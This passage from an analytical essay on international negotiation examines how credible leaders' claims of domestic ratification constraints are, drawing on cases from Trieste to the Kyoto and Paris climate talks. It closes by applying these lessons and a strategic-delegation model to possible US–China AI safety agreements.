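Yet such statements sometimes work. In the 1954 talks over Trieste, a city that Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed, the weak Italian government warned that it could lose the next election unless it got something there. Putnam reports that the British negotiator Geoffrey Harrison later recalled the Italians playing this card two or three times and said that "it almost always took a trick". Harrison also called such complaints the natural thing to say, so he evidently knew that everyone made them and still found some of them persuasive. The Italian government may well have been telling the truth, but the tactic's success doesn't prove it.

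### How sure B has to be

Let *p* be the probability, in B's judgement, that the limit of 50 is real. If B asks A to carry 50, it gains 10 in either case. If B asks for 70, it gains 30 when the limit is invented and nothing when it is real, so its expected gain is 30 × (1 − *p*). B does better to ask for 50 only if

10 ≥ 30 × (1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 2/3.

B should therefore insist on 70 even when it thinks the limit is probably real. If *p* is 0.6, asking for 70 gives B an expected gain of 12, compared with 10 for asking for 50. But if the limit is real, as B thinks is 60% likely, the talks fail and the two leaders lose a combined gain of 30. Neither leader is being unreasonable, since A's told the truth and B's chose the option with the higher expected gain.

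The threshold depends on how much B could gain by insisting. If A's leader would carry at most 60 instead of 70, B could gain at most 20 by insisting and would yield once *p* reached one half.

B can also choose a demand in the middle, which matters because leaders may exaggerate a real limit rather than invent one. Suppose B thinks it equally likely that the legislature's limit is 50, that it is 60, and that there is none. If B asks for 50, it gains 10 for certain. If it asks for 60, it gains 20 two times in three, for an expected gain of 13.3. If it asks for 70, it gains 30 one time in three, for an expected gain of 10. B therefore does best by asking for 60. The leader who exaggerated then agrees to his legislature's real limit, the leader who invented a limit concedes 10 units less than he would have accepted, and the truthful leader gets no deal.

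The same arithmetic shows how strong B's evidence must be. Suppose B starts with *p* at 0.4, every leader with a real limit complains about it, and so do nine in ten leaders without one. Hearing the complaint raises *p* only to about 0.43. To raise it to 2/3, B needs evidence that is three times as likely to appear when the limit is real as when it isn't.

### Evidence that costs something

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) describes the usual solution to this problem. A person who is telling the truth can do something that a bluffer would not find worth copying.

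Since being believed is worth 20 to either kind of leader in the example, B can use the evidence to tell them apart only if a leader would lose more than 20 by faking it and less than 20 by showing a true limit. If both kinds would lose 15 by producing the evidence, both will produce it and B learns nothing, and if both would lose 25, neither will produce it. The evidence must therefore be easier to produce for the leader who is telling the truth. A vote in the legislature might meet this condition. A leader whose legislators oppose the terms only has to let them vote, whereas a bluffer has to persuade his legislators to reject terms they would accept, and hope that none of them tells B.

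*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make their signals credible. They can sink costs by immediately spending something they won't get back, such as the expense of mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't do what they said. Quek added two more types of cost. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are incurred immediately, but leaders can recover them by keeping their word.

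In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible than a costless one only when they were high. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. The experiments measured how credible a signal looked, not whether people were right to believe it, and Quek developed the theory for threats and promises rather than for claims about a legislature. Still, the results for the first three kinds of cost fit the arithmetic. A gesture that costs A's leader 2 or 3 units should not convince B, because a bluffer would accept that loss to save 20.

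### Public pledges and audience costs

A public pledge never to carry more than 50 units looks like an easy way for A's leader to risk a political penalty at home. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the domestic penalty a leader faces after making a commitment abroad and then backing down.

How well the pledge works depends on how much the leader would lose by breaking it. If he would lose 5 units, he would still accept a burden of 65, because his gain of 5 from the agreement would offset that loss. B's best final demand then falls only from 70 to 65. The pledge protects him at 50 only if he would lose at least 20 by breaking it and B knows this. A pledge that strong would create a constraint, but it would not be evidence that he had one beforehand.

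Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats that left them no way out, because they thought such threats imprudent. They were usually vague about when they would act and what would provoke them, so that they could later deny that the other side had done what they warned against. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched the leader's earlier statements. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They also found that authoritarian governments did not interpret democratic leaders' threats as audience cost theory assumes.

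Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, reaches a similar conclusion about the Cold War, arguing that governments avoided tying their hands because they wanted to remain free to stay out of the wrong war. Schelling and others had instead described alliances, small troop deployments and brinkmanship as ways governments tied their hands.

This evidence has limits. A leader who fears punishment will avoid making empty threats, so audience costs could influence his behaviour even if no one ever punishes him. Snyder and Borghard acknowledge this problem and tried to get around it by examining decision-making within each crisis. The findings also come from situations in which a mistake could mean war. A leader who promises never to accept foreign inspectors risks losing a useful agreement, which is much less serious than war, so he may be more willing to give up his flexibility.

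The most useful finding for B is that voters care about substance. In the few cases where audience costs did appear, the public already wanted a hard line and had often pushed the leader into making the threat. B should therefore ask whether A's voters would object to carrying 60 units if their leader had never mentioned the number. If they would, he is constrained with or without the pledge; otherwise, he can probably explain the change to them.

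He might do even better by proposing the change himself. *The Power of Compromise (2020)* argues that leaders can reduce or even eliminate public constraints by initiating compromises, and tests the public's response with survey experiments. If this argument is right, B could privately suggest that A's leader announce a figure of 55 as his own idea.

### What B can check

B needs to look for evidence that is easier to produce when the constraint is real. Each of the following tests can lead B to accept a false claim or reject a true one.

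**Opposition on record before the talks.** If legislators voted against foreign inspections three years ago, they can hardly have done it to help this year's negotiator, so this kind of evidence is hard to fake. But it can lead B to overestimate the opposition, because politicians often take strong positions when nothing depends on them and soften when they see a real text that offers their voters something. B also can't assume that no record means no opposition, since on a new subject nobody may have had a reason to take a position. Putnam notes that public controversy often brings in people who are less worried about ending up without an agreement, so real opposition can appear halfway through the talks.

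**A ratifier with the power to block.** B can check whether the legislature has to approve the agreement, how many votes would defeat it, and whether the leader could avoid a vote by using a different legal form. A claimed constraint is weak if the people named can only complain. Yugoslavia's negotiator at Trieste later dismissed the difficulty of winning over nationalist Slovenes, because the government could always influence public opinion if it wanted to. But people with a legal veto may not intend to use it, and groups without one, such as trade unions, can still block an agreement. B may also wrongly dismiss real opposition inside a closed political system, where there is less public evidence of it.

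B can also talk to the ratifiers. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see Schmidt, then discussed his political problems with Schmidt at length in private. Byrd and Carter convinced Schmidt that Carter could not lift oil price controls immediately but could do it by 1981. Similarly, A's leader has to persuade B that a text at 50 will pass and one at 55 won't. If B thinks a legislature with a real limit would pass even the 50-unit text only four times in five, B should yield only if it thinks the limit is at least 71% likely to be real, up from 67%. Putnam adds that such a precise limit is more believable when it falls at an obvious point, such as an equal split. A limit of 50 out of 100 has this advantage, though a leader inventing a limit would probably choose 50 for the same reason.

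Ratifiers may have their own reasons to mislead a negotiator who consults them. During Italy's negotiations with the International Monetary Fund in 1977, the Fund's negotiator consulted the unions and left-wing leaders directly and changed his proposal to win their support. But Putnam also cites the economist Luigi Spaventa, who argued that the unions and the Communists actually favoured austerity and found the Fund's demands helpful in dealing with their own members. If so, they acted much as Schmidt did at Bonn.

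**Effort to win consent.** A leader who wants an agreement will work to get it approved. Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements to approve the Panama Canal treaties. If A's leader says that the legislature is the only obstacle but has never asked a legislator to reconsider, B has reason to doubt him. But he may be lobbying privately, or may have counted the votes and decided that lobbying was hopeless. Visible effort can also mislead B. Wilson toured the country to build support for the Treaty of Versailles, then refused the reservations that would have made ratification possible. B should therefore look for efforts to win approval for the specific concession it wants.

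**The same story at home and abroad.** A's leader may tell B that he would gladly carry 60 units if he could, and tell his own legislators that 60 would be an outrage. The second statement helps create the opposition he complains about in the first. But a sincere leader may also need to tell them different things, because he might lose the votes he was trying to win if he told his legislature that he agreed with the foreigners. Telling both the same story also proves little, since Schmidt sounded reluctant both in Bonn and abroad.

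Combining these tests helps only if they are reasonably independent. Two independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to appear when the limit is real as when it is not, would raise *p* from 0.4 to about 0.73, enough for B to yield. If the leader's office arranged both, B should count them as one.

### Signing subject to consent

B can go further than any of these checks by asking A's leader to sign a text under which A carries 60 units, conditional on the legislature's consent, and to promise to submit it for a yes-or-no vote by a set date. The deadline is meant to stop him from signing the text and never submitting it. Putnam mentions a similar tactic used by the side claiming the constraint, in which a negotiator submits a trial agreement to show that it can't pass.

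If the text passes, the claimed limit of 50 was false and A carries 60. If it fails, B has better evidence that the limit is real than any speech could provide, though a bluffing leader could have quietly asked his allies to vote no.

The legislators might also reject 60 in the hope of a better offer, like the patient ratifiers in Humphreys's model. If they have no real limit and value the agreement as their leader does, they gain 10 at 60 units and 20 at 50, so they will accept 60 only if they think the chance of getting 50 afterwards is less than one half. B would therefore like to promise that no further offer will follow a rejection. But once the vote has failed, B will want to offer 50 to gain 10 rather than nothing, and the legislators can foresee this. Putnam suggests that a similar hope for a better second proposal might explain Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's opposition to the Treaty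 of Versailles. B can make the test stronger if reopening the talks would take a long time or require other governments' agreement.

A bluffer has an obvious reason to refuse this arrangement. But a sincere leader may refuse it too, for several reasons.

A leader may avoid a vote because losing it would damage the rest of his programme by more than the agreement is worth to him. Putnam observes that the more political capital a leader expects to use on an agreement, the less likely he is to submit it. The timing may also be bad. After Bonn, Carter's domestic advisers got the full decontrol of oil prices delayed until after the 1980 election.

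An agreement might also need the votes of the leader's opponents to pass, and break up the coalition that keeps him in office. Two scholars quoted by Putnam judged that when the United States and West Germany were discussing the neutron bomb in 1978, a Christian Democratic government in Bonn might have been able to ask for its deployment, but that this was nearly impossible for a Social Democratic government. A leader in this position is describing a real difficulty, but it isn't a genuine constraint in the strict sense, because the agreement could pass if he were willing to sacrifice his career.

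Publicity can be harmful too. A text becomes public once the legislature debates it, and legislators who have voted against 60 may find it awkward to vote for 55 later. The leader could instead sound them out in private, which carries less risk for him but gives B less to observe.

B should therefore treat a refusal to submit as evidence against the claim, but not as proof. Suppose B starts with *p* at 0.75, and that all bluffers would refuse but only half of sincere leaders would. A refusal lowers *p* to 0.6, which changes B's best demand from 50 to 70, although the leader is still more likely than not to be telling the truth. Before acting on the refusal, B could offer a later date or a confidential vote in committee. If the leader refuses every version, the claim becomes harder to believe.

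### Being caught

A leader who expects to negotiate with B again should worry about his reputation. If a bluff would save him 20 units and he has a one-in-four chance of being caught, bluffing leaves him worse off on average only if being caught would lose him more than 80 units in later negotiations.

B would share this loss. If A's leader has lied before, B will be less likely to believe him when he has a real limit, and the talks may fail, in which case he would lose 20 and B would lose 10.

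It is difficult, however, to catch a leader who exaggerates his domestic constraints. An exaggerated limit usually goes untested, because B accepts the terms the leader wants and the legislature never votes on the ones he called impossible. The clearest sign of a bluff is that the leader later accepts those terms, but he can always say he changed his legislators' minds. It is also unclear whether the leader or his country would lose credibility if he were caught. Putnam calls it an important empirical question how far a country's reputation attaches to its negotiators, and theirs to the country. A new government might or might not be distrusted for its predecessor's bluffs.

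Negotiators can also gain from a reputation for delivering what they promise. Putnam considers a proven ability to do so one of the major strengths of Robert Strauss, the American trade representative in the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s. A leader who constantly says that his legislature ties his hands gives up this reputation. His counterparts may conclude that he can't deliver anything, or pretend to think so in order to ask for more generous terms as compensation for the risk that his legislature won't ratify the agreement.

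### Offering to help

B doesn't always have to determine whether a claimed constraint is genuine before responding. In *“Level II” Negotiation Strategies* (INSS, 2015), James Sebenius argues that negotiators can serve their own interests by helping the other side with its domestic constituencies, for example by writing compensation for those constituencies into the deal.

In the example, B could ask which legislators object to 60 units and what would change their minds. A leader with a real problem has a reason to answer, because the answer may get him an agreement, while a leader who invented the problem has no such legislators to name and would rather receive the concession himself. Putnam recommends judging payments meant to win over legislators by how much they improve the chance of ratification, rather than by their value to the whole country. A small benefit for the last few undecided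 legislators may improve that chance more than a large one for those who would vote yes anyway.

The response to an offer of help can also mislead B. A sincere leader may decline because he fears that foreign involvement would embarrass his supporters and strengthen the opposition. If B is generous to everyone A's leader names as an obstacle, legislators who had no objection may claim one to get the same treatment.

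## What trade, European, climate and arms talks show

In the 100-unit example, we can calculate how much a legislature helps A's leader by working out the same talks without it. Real talks happen only once, so researchers test the Schelling conjecture by comparing negotiators who faced strong opposition at home with negotiators who faced less. They then have to rule out other differences between them as the cause of the outcome.

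### Farm subsidies and the French veto

Trade talks between the United States and the European Union are a useful test because the two sides were evenly matched. In 1997 each had an economy of about $8 trillion and sold about a fifth of its exports to the other. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000), in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, observe that the EU tended to do better against the Americans than most other US trading partners did, and they credit its institutions. The European Commission negotiates for all the member states, but the states give it instructions and must approve the result. When approval must be unanimous, the most reluctant member limits what the EU can accept. American negotiators with "fast-track" authority needed only a simple majority in Congress.

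Their main case is the farm trade part of the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks that began in 1986. The Americans proposed ending all farm subsidies by 2000. France and its allies would accept so little change that the Europeans' joint offer lay outside the American win-set. Attempts to finish the talks failed in December 1990 and again a year later. In 1992 the EU reformed its own farm policy and gave the Commission more freedom. That November, at Blair House in Washington, the Commission agreed to cut the volume of subsidised exports by 21 percent over six years.

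France denounced the deal, and its farmers protested violently. A centre-right coalition won the March 1993 election after a campaign in which the deal was a central issue. In September the twelve member states agreed to ask the Americans for a "clarification" and to approve the final result by consensus, which in effect gave France its veto back. The American fast-track authority was due to expire on 15 December, and the Americans reopened the deal and made concessions rather than risk a collapse. A member of their delegation later wrote that the French had achieved "a significant watering down" of it.

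This is one of the clearest historical examples of the Schelling conjecture, but the same veto had produced two years of deadlock. The talks moved when the member states gave the Commission more freedom to negotiate, and Europe's terms improved when they restricted it again. The American deadline was also a domestic constraint, but it weakened the Americans' position because it gave them more to lose by waiting. It is unclear whether the French constraint was genuine. The farmers' anger was real, but French politicians had also campaigned on it, and France's willingness to block a world trade agreement over the original text was never tested. The study's main weakness is that it rests on a single case, chosen as an illustration.

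Clark and colleagues also report a broader comparison from Duchesne's 1997 dissertation. It covers 75 cases between 1975 and 1993 in which the United States used Section 301, a law that lets it retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. The more veto points the target's political system had, the less the United States obtained. It did much better against Japan, where a government with a parliamentary majority faces no institutional veto, than against the EU.

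But Japan also had more to lose from a trade war. On a measure that accounts for the size of each economy, the United States and the EU were about equally vulnerable to an interruption of their trade, while Japan was four times as vulnerable as the United States to an interruption of theirs. Clark and colleagues accept that this balance may explain part of Europe's success. They also think most disputes end before becoming formal cases, either because the American complaint is weak or because the target gives in, and those disputes are missing from the 75.

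### The Amsterdam treaty

When EU governments negotiated the Amsterdam treaty of 1997, they remembered that Danish voters had rejected the previous treaty, Maastricht, in June 1992. *In View of Ratification* (Hug and König 2002) describes how the fifteen governments reduced the Amsterdam draft to what all of them could get ratified, mainly by dropping contentious issues. The governments wanted above all to avoid starting debates at home, and ratification passed almost unnoticed. States with domestic constraints in more areas also gained more from the treaty.

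König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, extended this work. They used an opinion survey from the spring of 1997 to estimate how far each party's voters wanted the EU to take over various policies, and assumed that the party agreed with its voters. They then identified the party whose votes each government needed for ratification. If fewer than half of that party's voters supported integration in a policy area, they counted the government as constrained in that area. Finland was constrained in five of the six substantive policy areas.

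In their bargaining model, more constraints make a government more patient. Finland could therefore move the outcome five-sixths of the way towards its own position when bargaining against the European Parliament, which had no constraints. This version of the model came closer to the real treaty than one in which the European Parliament made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Governments did best if they moderately favoured integration and had a more sceptical parliament at home. Denmark was one such government, and its preferences were the closest of any member state's to the final treaty. Strongly integrationist governments with sceptical parliaments, such as those of France and Italy, ended up further from what they wanted.

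König and Slapin's model treats domestic constraints as a source of patience, and patience always brings better terms in this kind of bargaining, so the model partly assumes the result it is meant to test. By their measure, Britain had no constraints on questions about EU institutions, so in the model it had no patience and accepted the European Parliament's opening offer in full. König and Slapin concede that this was unlikely, and it produced their least accurate prediction.

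Denmark's success also has more than one possible explanation. Its government may have ended up close to the outcome because it moved the outcome, or because it already wanted something the others would accept. König and Slapin suggest a further explanation that their measure could not capture. A Danish government needed either five-sixths of parliament or a referendum to ratify the treaty, and all the negotiators knew how the last referendum had gone. By the tests B applied to A's leader, Denmark's evidence was unusually good, because the opposition was on record and the ratifiers had the power to block the treaty.

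### Everyday European laws

Constraints seem to matter much less in ordinary EU legislation. In *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, Schneider, Finke and Bailer examined 162 disputed issues in 66 proposals that EU governments discussed in 1999 and 2000. More than 150 expert interviews supplied each government's position, on a scale from 0 to 100, and usually the outcome as well. The researchers first predicted each outcome with the Nash solution, using little more than the positions. They then gave extra weight to governments that faced a powerful parliamentary committee on European affairs whose members disagreed with them. If the Schelling conjecture held, this should have improved the predictions.

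It was slightly worse. The table shows the average distance between predictions and outcomes. Under consultation, the governments decide after hearing the European Parliament, while under co-decision the Parliament must also agree.

| Procedure | Issues | Error without domestic constraints | Error with domestic constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| All issues | 162 | 20.96 | 22.85 |
| Consultation, majority vote | 55 | 21.29 | 23.94 |
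| Consultation, unanimity | 39 | 16.31 | 16.07 |
| Co-decision, majority vote | 56 | 23.66 | 26.30 |
| Co-decision, unanimity | 12 | 22.00 | 24.11 |

The only improvement came in one of the two groups where every government had a veto, and it is too small to mean much. With fifteen governments negotiating, constraints that pull in opposite directions may cancel out. Most European governments also have a majority in their own parliaments, so government and parliament seldom disagree. However, the measure has a clear weakness: it covers only parliament, so a minister under heavy pressure from farmers or manufacturers would count as unconstrained.

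Industry did constrain ministers in the dispute over what may be called chocolate. Belgium, France and the Netherlands opposed a plan to permit vegetable fats other than cocoa butter, and Belgian and French chocolate makers lobbied hard against it. Bailer and Schneider (2006) note in *Nash versus Schelling?* that Belgium and France postponed the law for many years. But the final version allowed up to six vegetable fats, provided they came from developing countries.

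The chapter then tests several ways of adding domestic constraints to the Nash solution, and finds that none predicts EU laws much better than the plain version. The best of them combined the formal powers of domestic institutions with differences in ideology. A version based on how often negotiators made threats did badly. For someone in B's position, this suggests paying less attention to a negotiator's threats than to who at home could block the agreement and whether they disagree with it.

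Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006), in *Evidence with insight*, offer a reason why hard bargaining is rare in this setting. EU governments try to reach unanimous decisions even when the rules let a majority decide. Coalitions change from one subject to the next, so ministers in the majority make concessions to those in the minority, whose support they may need later, and expect something in return. Regular threats would damage this arrangement.

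Johansson, in *Behavioural Effects of Domestic Constraints in EU Council Negotiations*, likewise concludes that the European research gives some support to the Schelling conjecture in large treaty bargains but not in legislation. He adds that researchers have mostly compared constraints with outcomes, and have rarely checked whether constrained negotiators behave differently or whether anyone finds them more credible.

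### The Senate and the climate, 1997 to 2015

In climate talks, American negotiators cited the same domestic constraint for eighteen years, under presidents who wanted to use it for different purposes. In 1995, the United States and other governments agreed in Berlin that the next climate treaty would contain no new commitments for developing countries. In July 1997, five months before the talks were due to finish in Kyoto, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. Under the resolution, the United States should not sign a treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that required rich countries to cut emissions unless developing countries took on scheduled commitments in the same period.

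Few claimed constraints do so well on the tests. The opposition was on record before the final talks, and it came from the Senate, which would have to approve the treaty and where 34 votes are enough to block one. But the resolution had no legal force and senators risked nothing by supporting it, so people with very different views could vote for it together. John Kerry, who wanted a climate treaty, was one of the 95 who did. The vote was strong evidence that a treaty without any commitments from developing countries would fail. It did not show whether 67 senators would accept a modest promise from China or India.

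President Clinton took a softer version of the Senate's main condition to Kyoto, offering to accept binding obligations only if key developing countries "meaningfully" participated. He also offered to return American emissions to their 1990 level by 2008–2012, while the EU wanted industrial countries to go 15 percent below that level by 2010. On 8 December Vice President Al Gore arrived and told the American delegation to be more flexible. The Americans accepted a 7 percent cut and won the right to trade emission permits, which they had badly wanted. They got no commitments from developing countries, which could point out that everyone had agreed in Berlin not to ask for any.

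The constraint may have helped the Americans on the size of the cut and on trading, though they had their own reasons to want both. It got them nothing on the one condition the Senate had spelled out, and by accepting the text anyway, they made the constraint look like a bargaining posture. A negotiator who says his legislature will reject a text and then accepts it either was bluffing or can't get the text ratified.

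Immediately after the Kyoto conference, the Clinton administration announced that it would not send the protocol to the Senate until key developing countries took part. It signed the protocol in November 1998 and kept pressing those countries. Argentina and Kazakhstan showed some willingness, but China and India did not, and Clinton never submitted the protocol. A president bluffing about Senate opposition might have done the same, but the protocol's opponents wanted a vote. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, demanded that Clinton submit it. Opponents who demand a vote presumably expect to win it, and Clinton would have had trouble arranging such a demand if he had invented the opposition.

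In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to four senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol because it exempted most of the world and would harm the economy. He cited the Senate's 95 to 0 vote as support. By then the Senate's opposition was no longer decisive, because Bush would have rejected the protocol without it. He stated his own position openly, as Wilson had on the Treaty of Versailles.

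By the 2015 Paris conference, governments had stopped hoping that the Senate would change its mind. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister and the conference's chair, had told delegates in June that Congress would refuse any agreement put before it and that they needed a formula to bypass Congress. The Obama administration held that it could join without a Senate vote if the agreement created no new binding emission targets. The agreement therefore required countries to submit a climate plan and report on it, but let them choose their own targets, which no one could enforce.

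On the last day, American lawyers found that the final text said developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by setting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. Earlier drafts had said "should". Kerry, now Secretary of State, told Fabius that the United States could not accept the stronger word. An official read out the change back to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement.

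Republicans held 54 Senate seats in 2015, so a treaty with binding targets had no realistic chance of approval, and the administration was telling Americans the same thing it told other governments. In that sense the constraint was genuine. Whether this particular "shall" would have required a Senate vote was less certain. That was the judgement of the administration's own lawyers, and other governments couldn't test it in an afternoon. They also had little reason to, because losing the United States would have been much worse for them than changing one word.

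It is harder to say how much the constraint improved American terms. The EU and many small island states wanted binding targets and did not get them, but China and India did not want them either, so the Senate may have been only part of the reason. But because a president could join the Paris Agreement without a vote, a later president could also leave it without one, and Donald Trump has taken the United States out twice.

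### The test ban vote of 1999

Clinton was the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. Helms kept it from a vote for two years, partly because he wanted the Senate to consider other agreements first, including the Kyoto Protocol. Democrats kept demanding a vote. In the autumn of 1999 the Republican leadership abruptly offered them one within two weeks, and they accepted although they were far short of the 67 votes needed. When defeat became obvious, Clinton asked for a postponement and 62 senators signed a letter supporting it, but a small group of opponents refused to change the schedule. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against.

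The opposition was plainly genuine that day, but the two numbers do not fit a legislature with a fixed limit on what it will accept. At least 14 of the senators who asked for a delay did not vote for the treaty, but they would rather have left it pending than rejected it. B therefore takes a risk if it asks A's leader to put a signed text to a vote by a set date, because the deadline can lead the legislature to reject an agreement it might have approved two years later.

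The only evidence of what other governments learned from the Senate's 1999 vote against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is what they did afterwards. Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder had appealed to the Senate in *The New York Times* five days before the vote, with no apparent effect, so allies could see how little their support counted. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, including the United States, and some of the others waited for the Americans. Indonesia's foreign minister promised in 2009 that his country would ratify as soon as the United States did, but Indonesia gave up waiting and ratified in 2012. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position. It was using an involuntary defection from 24 years earlier to justify a voluntary one.

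The United States kept observing the moratorium on nuclear test explosions that it had begun in 1992. A government may therefore keep to a treaty's limits even after a vote to ratify it fails. Other countries lost the legal commitment and the inspections that would have come with it, but for many years they still got most of the restraint they had sought from the United States.

### The cases that leave no record

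Researchers mostly study talks that took place and signed agreements, so all this evidence underrepresents the subjects that governments dropped because they expected opposition at home. Governments often drop these subjects before anyone outside hears of them, as they did with much of the Amsterdam draft.

The 100-unit example shows how misleading this can be. Without a legislature, A's leader gains 15. Suppose instead that his legislature's limit is equally likely to be 55, 50, 45, 40, 35 or 30, that the leaders use the Nash solution, and that B signs even when it gains nothing. The first four limits lead to agreements in which A's leader gains 15, 20, 25 and 30, and the last two prevent an agreement. A researcher who looks only at the four signed agreements will find an average gain of 22.5 and conclude that constraints improve A's terms by half. Across all six cases, the leader's average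 gain is 15, the same as without a legislature, and B's average gain falls from 15 to 5.

Bluffs also distort the record, in a direction that depends on how researchers measure constraints. If they go by what negotiators said, every successful bluff counts as a constrained government that got good terms. The result may be accurate about claims, but it doesn't measure real opposition. If they go by the positions of parties in parliament, as König and Slapin did, the same bluffer counts as an unconstrained government that got good terms, and real constraints look less useful than they are. The signed text doesn't show which kind of government produced it in either case. The Americans never learned what France would have done in December 1993, and the record would look the same if France was bluffing.

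Some domestic constraints affect negotiations without anyone mentioning them. A government that knows what its counterpart's legislature would reject may leave it out of the opening offer, so the constraint never appears in the minutes.

A laboratory experiment could avoid these problems by assigning constraints to negotiators at random and recording the talks that fail. None of the studies above does this. Johansson interviewed officials from several member states about invented negotiating situations, which was a small step towards such an experiment, but the study was a pilot with few participants and its results were mainly about method. Until there is better evidence, the trade and treaty studies are best read as showing that constraints can improve the terms of an agreement when one is reached, not that a government should want to be constrained.

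### Which conditions carry over to AI

An AI agreement between the United States and China would resemble the Amsterdam treaty more than an ordinary European law, because neither government could outvote the other. It would also have only two parties. Schneider and colleagues point out that in two-sided talks, a small difference in constraints can in theory move the outcome almost all the way to the more constrained side's position, whereas in a large group the effects are scattered. A claim about the Senate or China's security services could therefore affect the outcome more than similar claims do in EU negotiations.

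The United States and China mostly lack the habits that restrain European ministers from exaggerating their domestic constraints. They do not trade favours on dozens of minor laws each year, so each has less to lose by exaggerating and more reason to expect the other to do so.

Denmark's referendum and the Byrd–Hagel vote were credible evidence of domestic constraints because outsiders could see them and both came before the final bargaining. A Senate resolution that set conditions for an AI treaty before negotiators had a text would be comparable evidence. China could hardly produce an equivalent. This might give American negotiators an advantage when they claim domestic constraints, but it would also make it harder for them to judge whether Chinese negotiators could deliver what they promised.

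Delay is likely to do more harm in AI negotiations than it did in the older cases. The farm talks survived two missed deadlines, and subsidies were no more dangerous in 1993 than in 1990. If governments spent three years waiting for each other's legislatures to soften on AI, they would be negotiating about different systems by the end.

In Paris, governments could leave out the part that the Senate would have refused and still have an agreement worth signing. That method suits the lighter kinds of AI agreement, in which two governments could promise to report incidents or compare testing methods and leave the details to each country. It doesn't suit a limit on AI training, which depends on the inspections that companies and security agencies are most likely to resist. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from five arms control and export control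 arrangements that effective verification will probably have to be the foundation of any international AI agreement. It also reports that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because the proposal might expose companies' proprietary information.

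## Sending a delegate tougher than the government

A government without a difficult legislature can still appoint a negotiator who wants an agreement less than it does, so that the other side has to offer more to reach one. Economists call this strategic delegation, which means appointing a negotiator whose preferences differ from one's own in order to change the outcome, and they call whoever makes the appointment the principal. Unlike an agent with limited authority, a tough delegate has the power to make concessions but doesn't want to.

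In AI safety talks, a hawkish delegate is a negotiator who values a safety commitment less, or distrusts the other side more, than the government that sent them does. A negotiator terrified of AI would not be hawkish in this sense, however stern they sounded about the technology, because their eagerness for safety commitments would make them a soft bargainer.

### A worked model

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from a real negotiation. Two states, A and B, each choose how much effort to put into AI safety. Each unit of effort by either state adds 1 to both states' payoffs, because both benefit when the risk falls. An effort of *g* also subtracts *g*²/2 from the payoff of the state that makes it, so each extra unit subtracts more than the one before.

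Without an agreement, A adds effort until the burden of adding a little more equals the benefit to A, which happens at *g* = 1. B does the same, and each state gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. But each state's effort also benefits the other, so together they do best if both continue until *g* = 2. Each then gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is 0.5 more than without an agreement.

Each government now sends a delegate who multiplies the benefit of safety by a weight, θ. An honest delegate shares the government's weight of 1, and a tougher one has a lower weight. If the talks fail, each delegate sets his own state's effort and, by the same reasoning as before, chooses *g* = θ. If the talks succeed, the delegates choose the efforts that maximise their joint payoff, calculated with their own weights. They then split the gain over failure equally through a side payment, in money or something like access to chips.

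Call the two weights *a* and *b*. A unit of effort by either state is worth *a* + *b* to the two delegates together, so both states make an effort of *a* + *b*. Before any payment, A's delegate values the agreement at 2*a*(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²/2 and failure at *a*(*a* + *b*) − *a*²/2. Writing the same two expressions for B's delegate, and choosing the payment that gives both the same gain, shows that B must pay A

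¾(*b*² − *a*²).

The state whose delegate cares less gets paid. A's government, which still values safety at its full weight, ends up with

2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²/2 + ¾(*b*² − *a*²).

Suppose B sends an honest delegate, so *b* = 1. A's payoff then changes with *a* at a rate of 1 − 2.5*a*, so it peaks at *a* = 0.4. With that delegate, both states make an effort of 1.4 and B pays A 0.63. A gets 2.8 − 0.98 + 0.63 = 2.45, and B gets 2.8 − 0.98 − 0.63 = 1.19.

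B now gets less than the 1.5 it would have had if nobody had negotiated and both governments had set their own effort. It still signs because, if the talks failed, A's delegate would make an effort of only 0.4 and B would get 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. A gains from sending the tougher delegate because doing so lowers what B would get without an agreement.

B can answer with a tough delegate of its own. Its best reply to A's weight of 0.4 is a weight of 0.64, which raises B's payoff to 1.35 and cuts A's to 1.73. A would then want to adjust too, and neither wants to change again once both weights satisfy 2 − 3.5θ = 0, or θ = 4/7. Each state then makes an effort of 8/7, neither pays the other, and each gets 16/7 − 32/49, or about 1.63. The agreement now adds 0.13 instead of 0.5, so the two governments lose roughly three quarters of the possible gain.

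| Weights of the delegates (A, B) | Effort by each state | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest governments, no deal | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 and 1 | 1.4 | 2.45 | 1.19 |
| 0.4 and 0.64 | 1.04 | 1.73 | 1.35 |
| 4/7 and 4/7 | 1.14 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

A does best by sending a delegate tougher than its government, whatever delegate B sends. Both sides would gain from a mutual promise to send honest delegates, but each would be tempted to break it.

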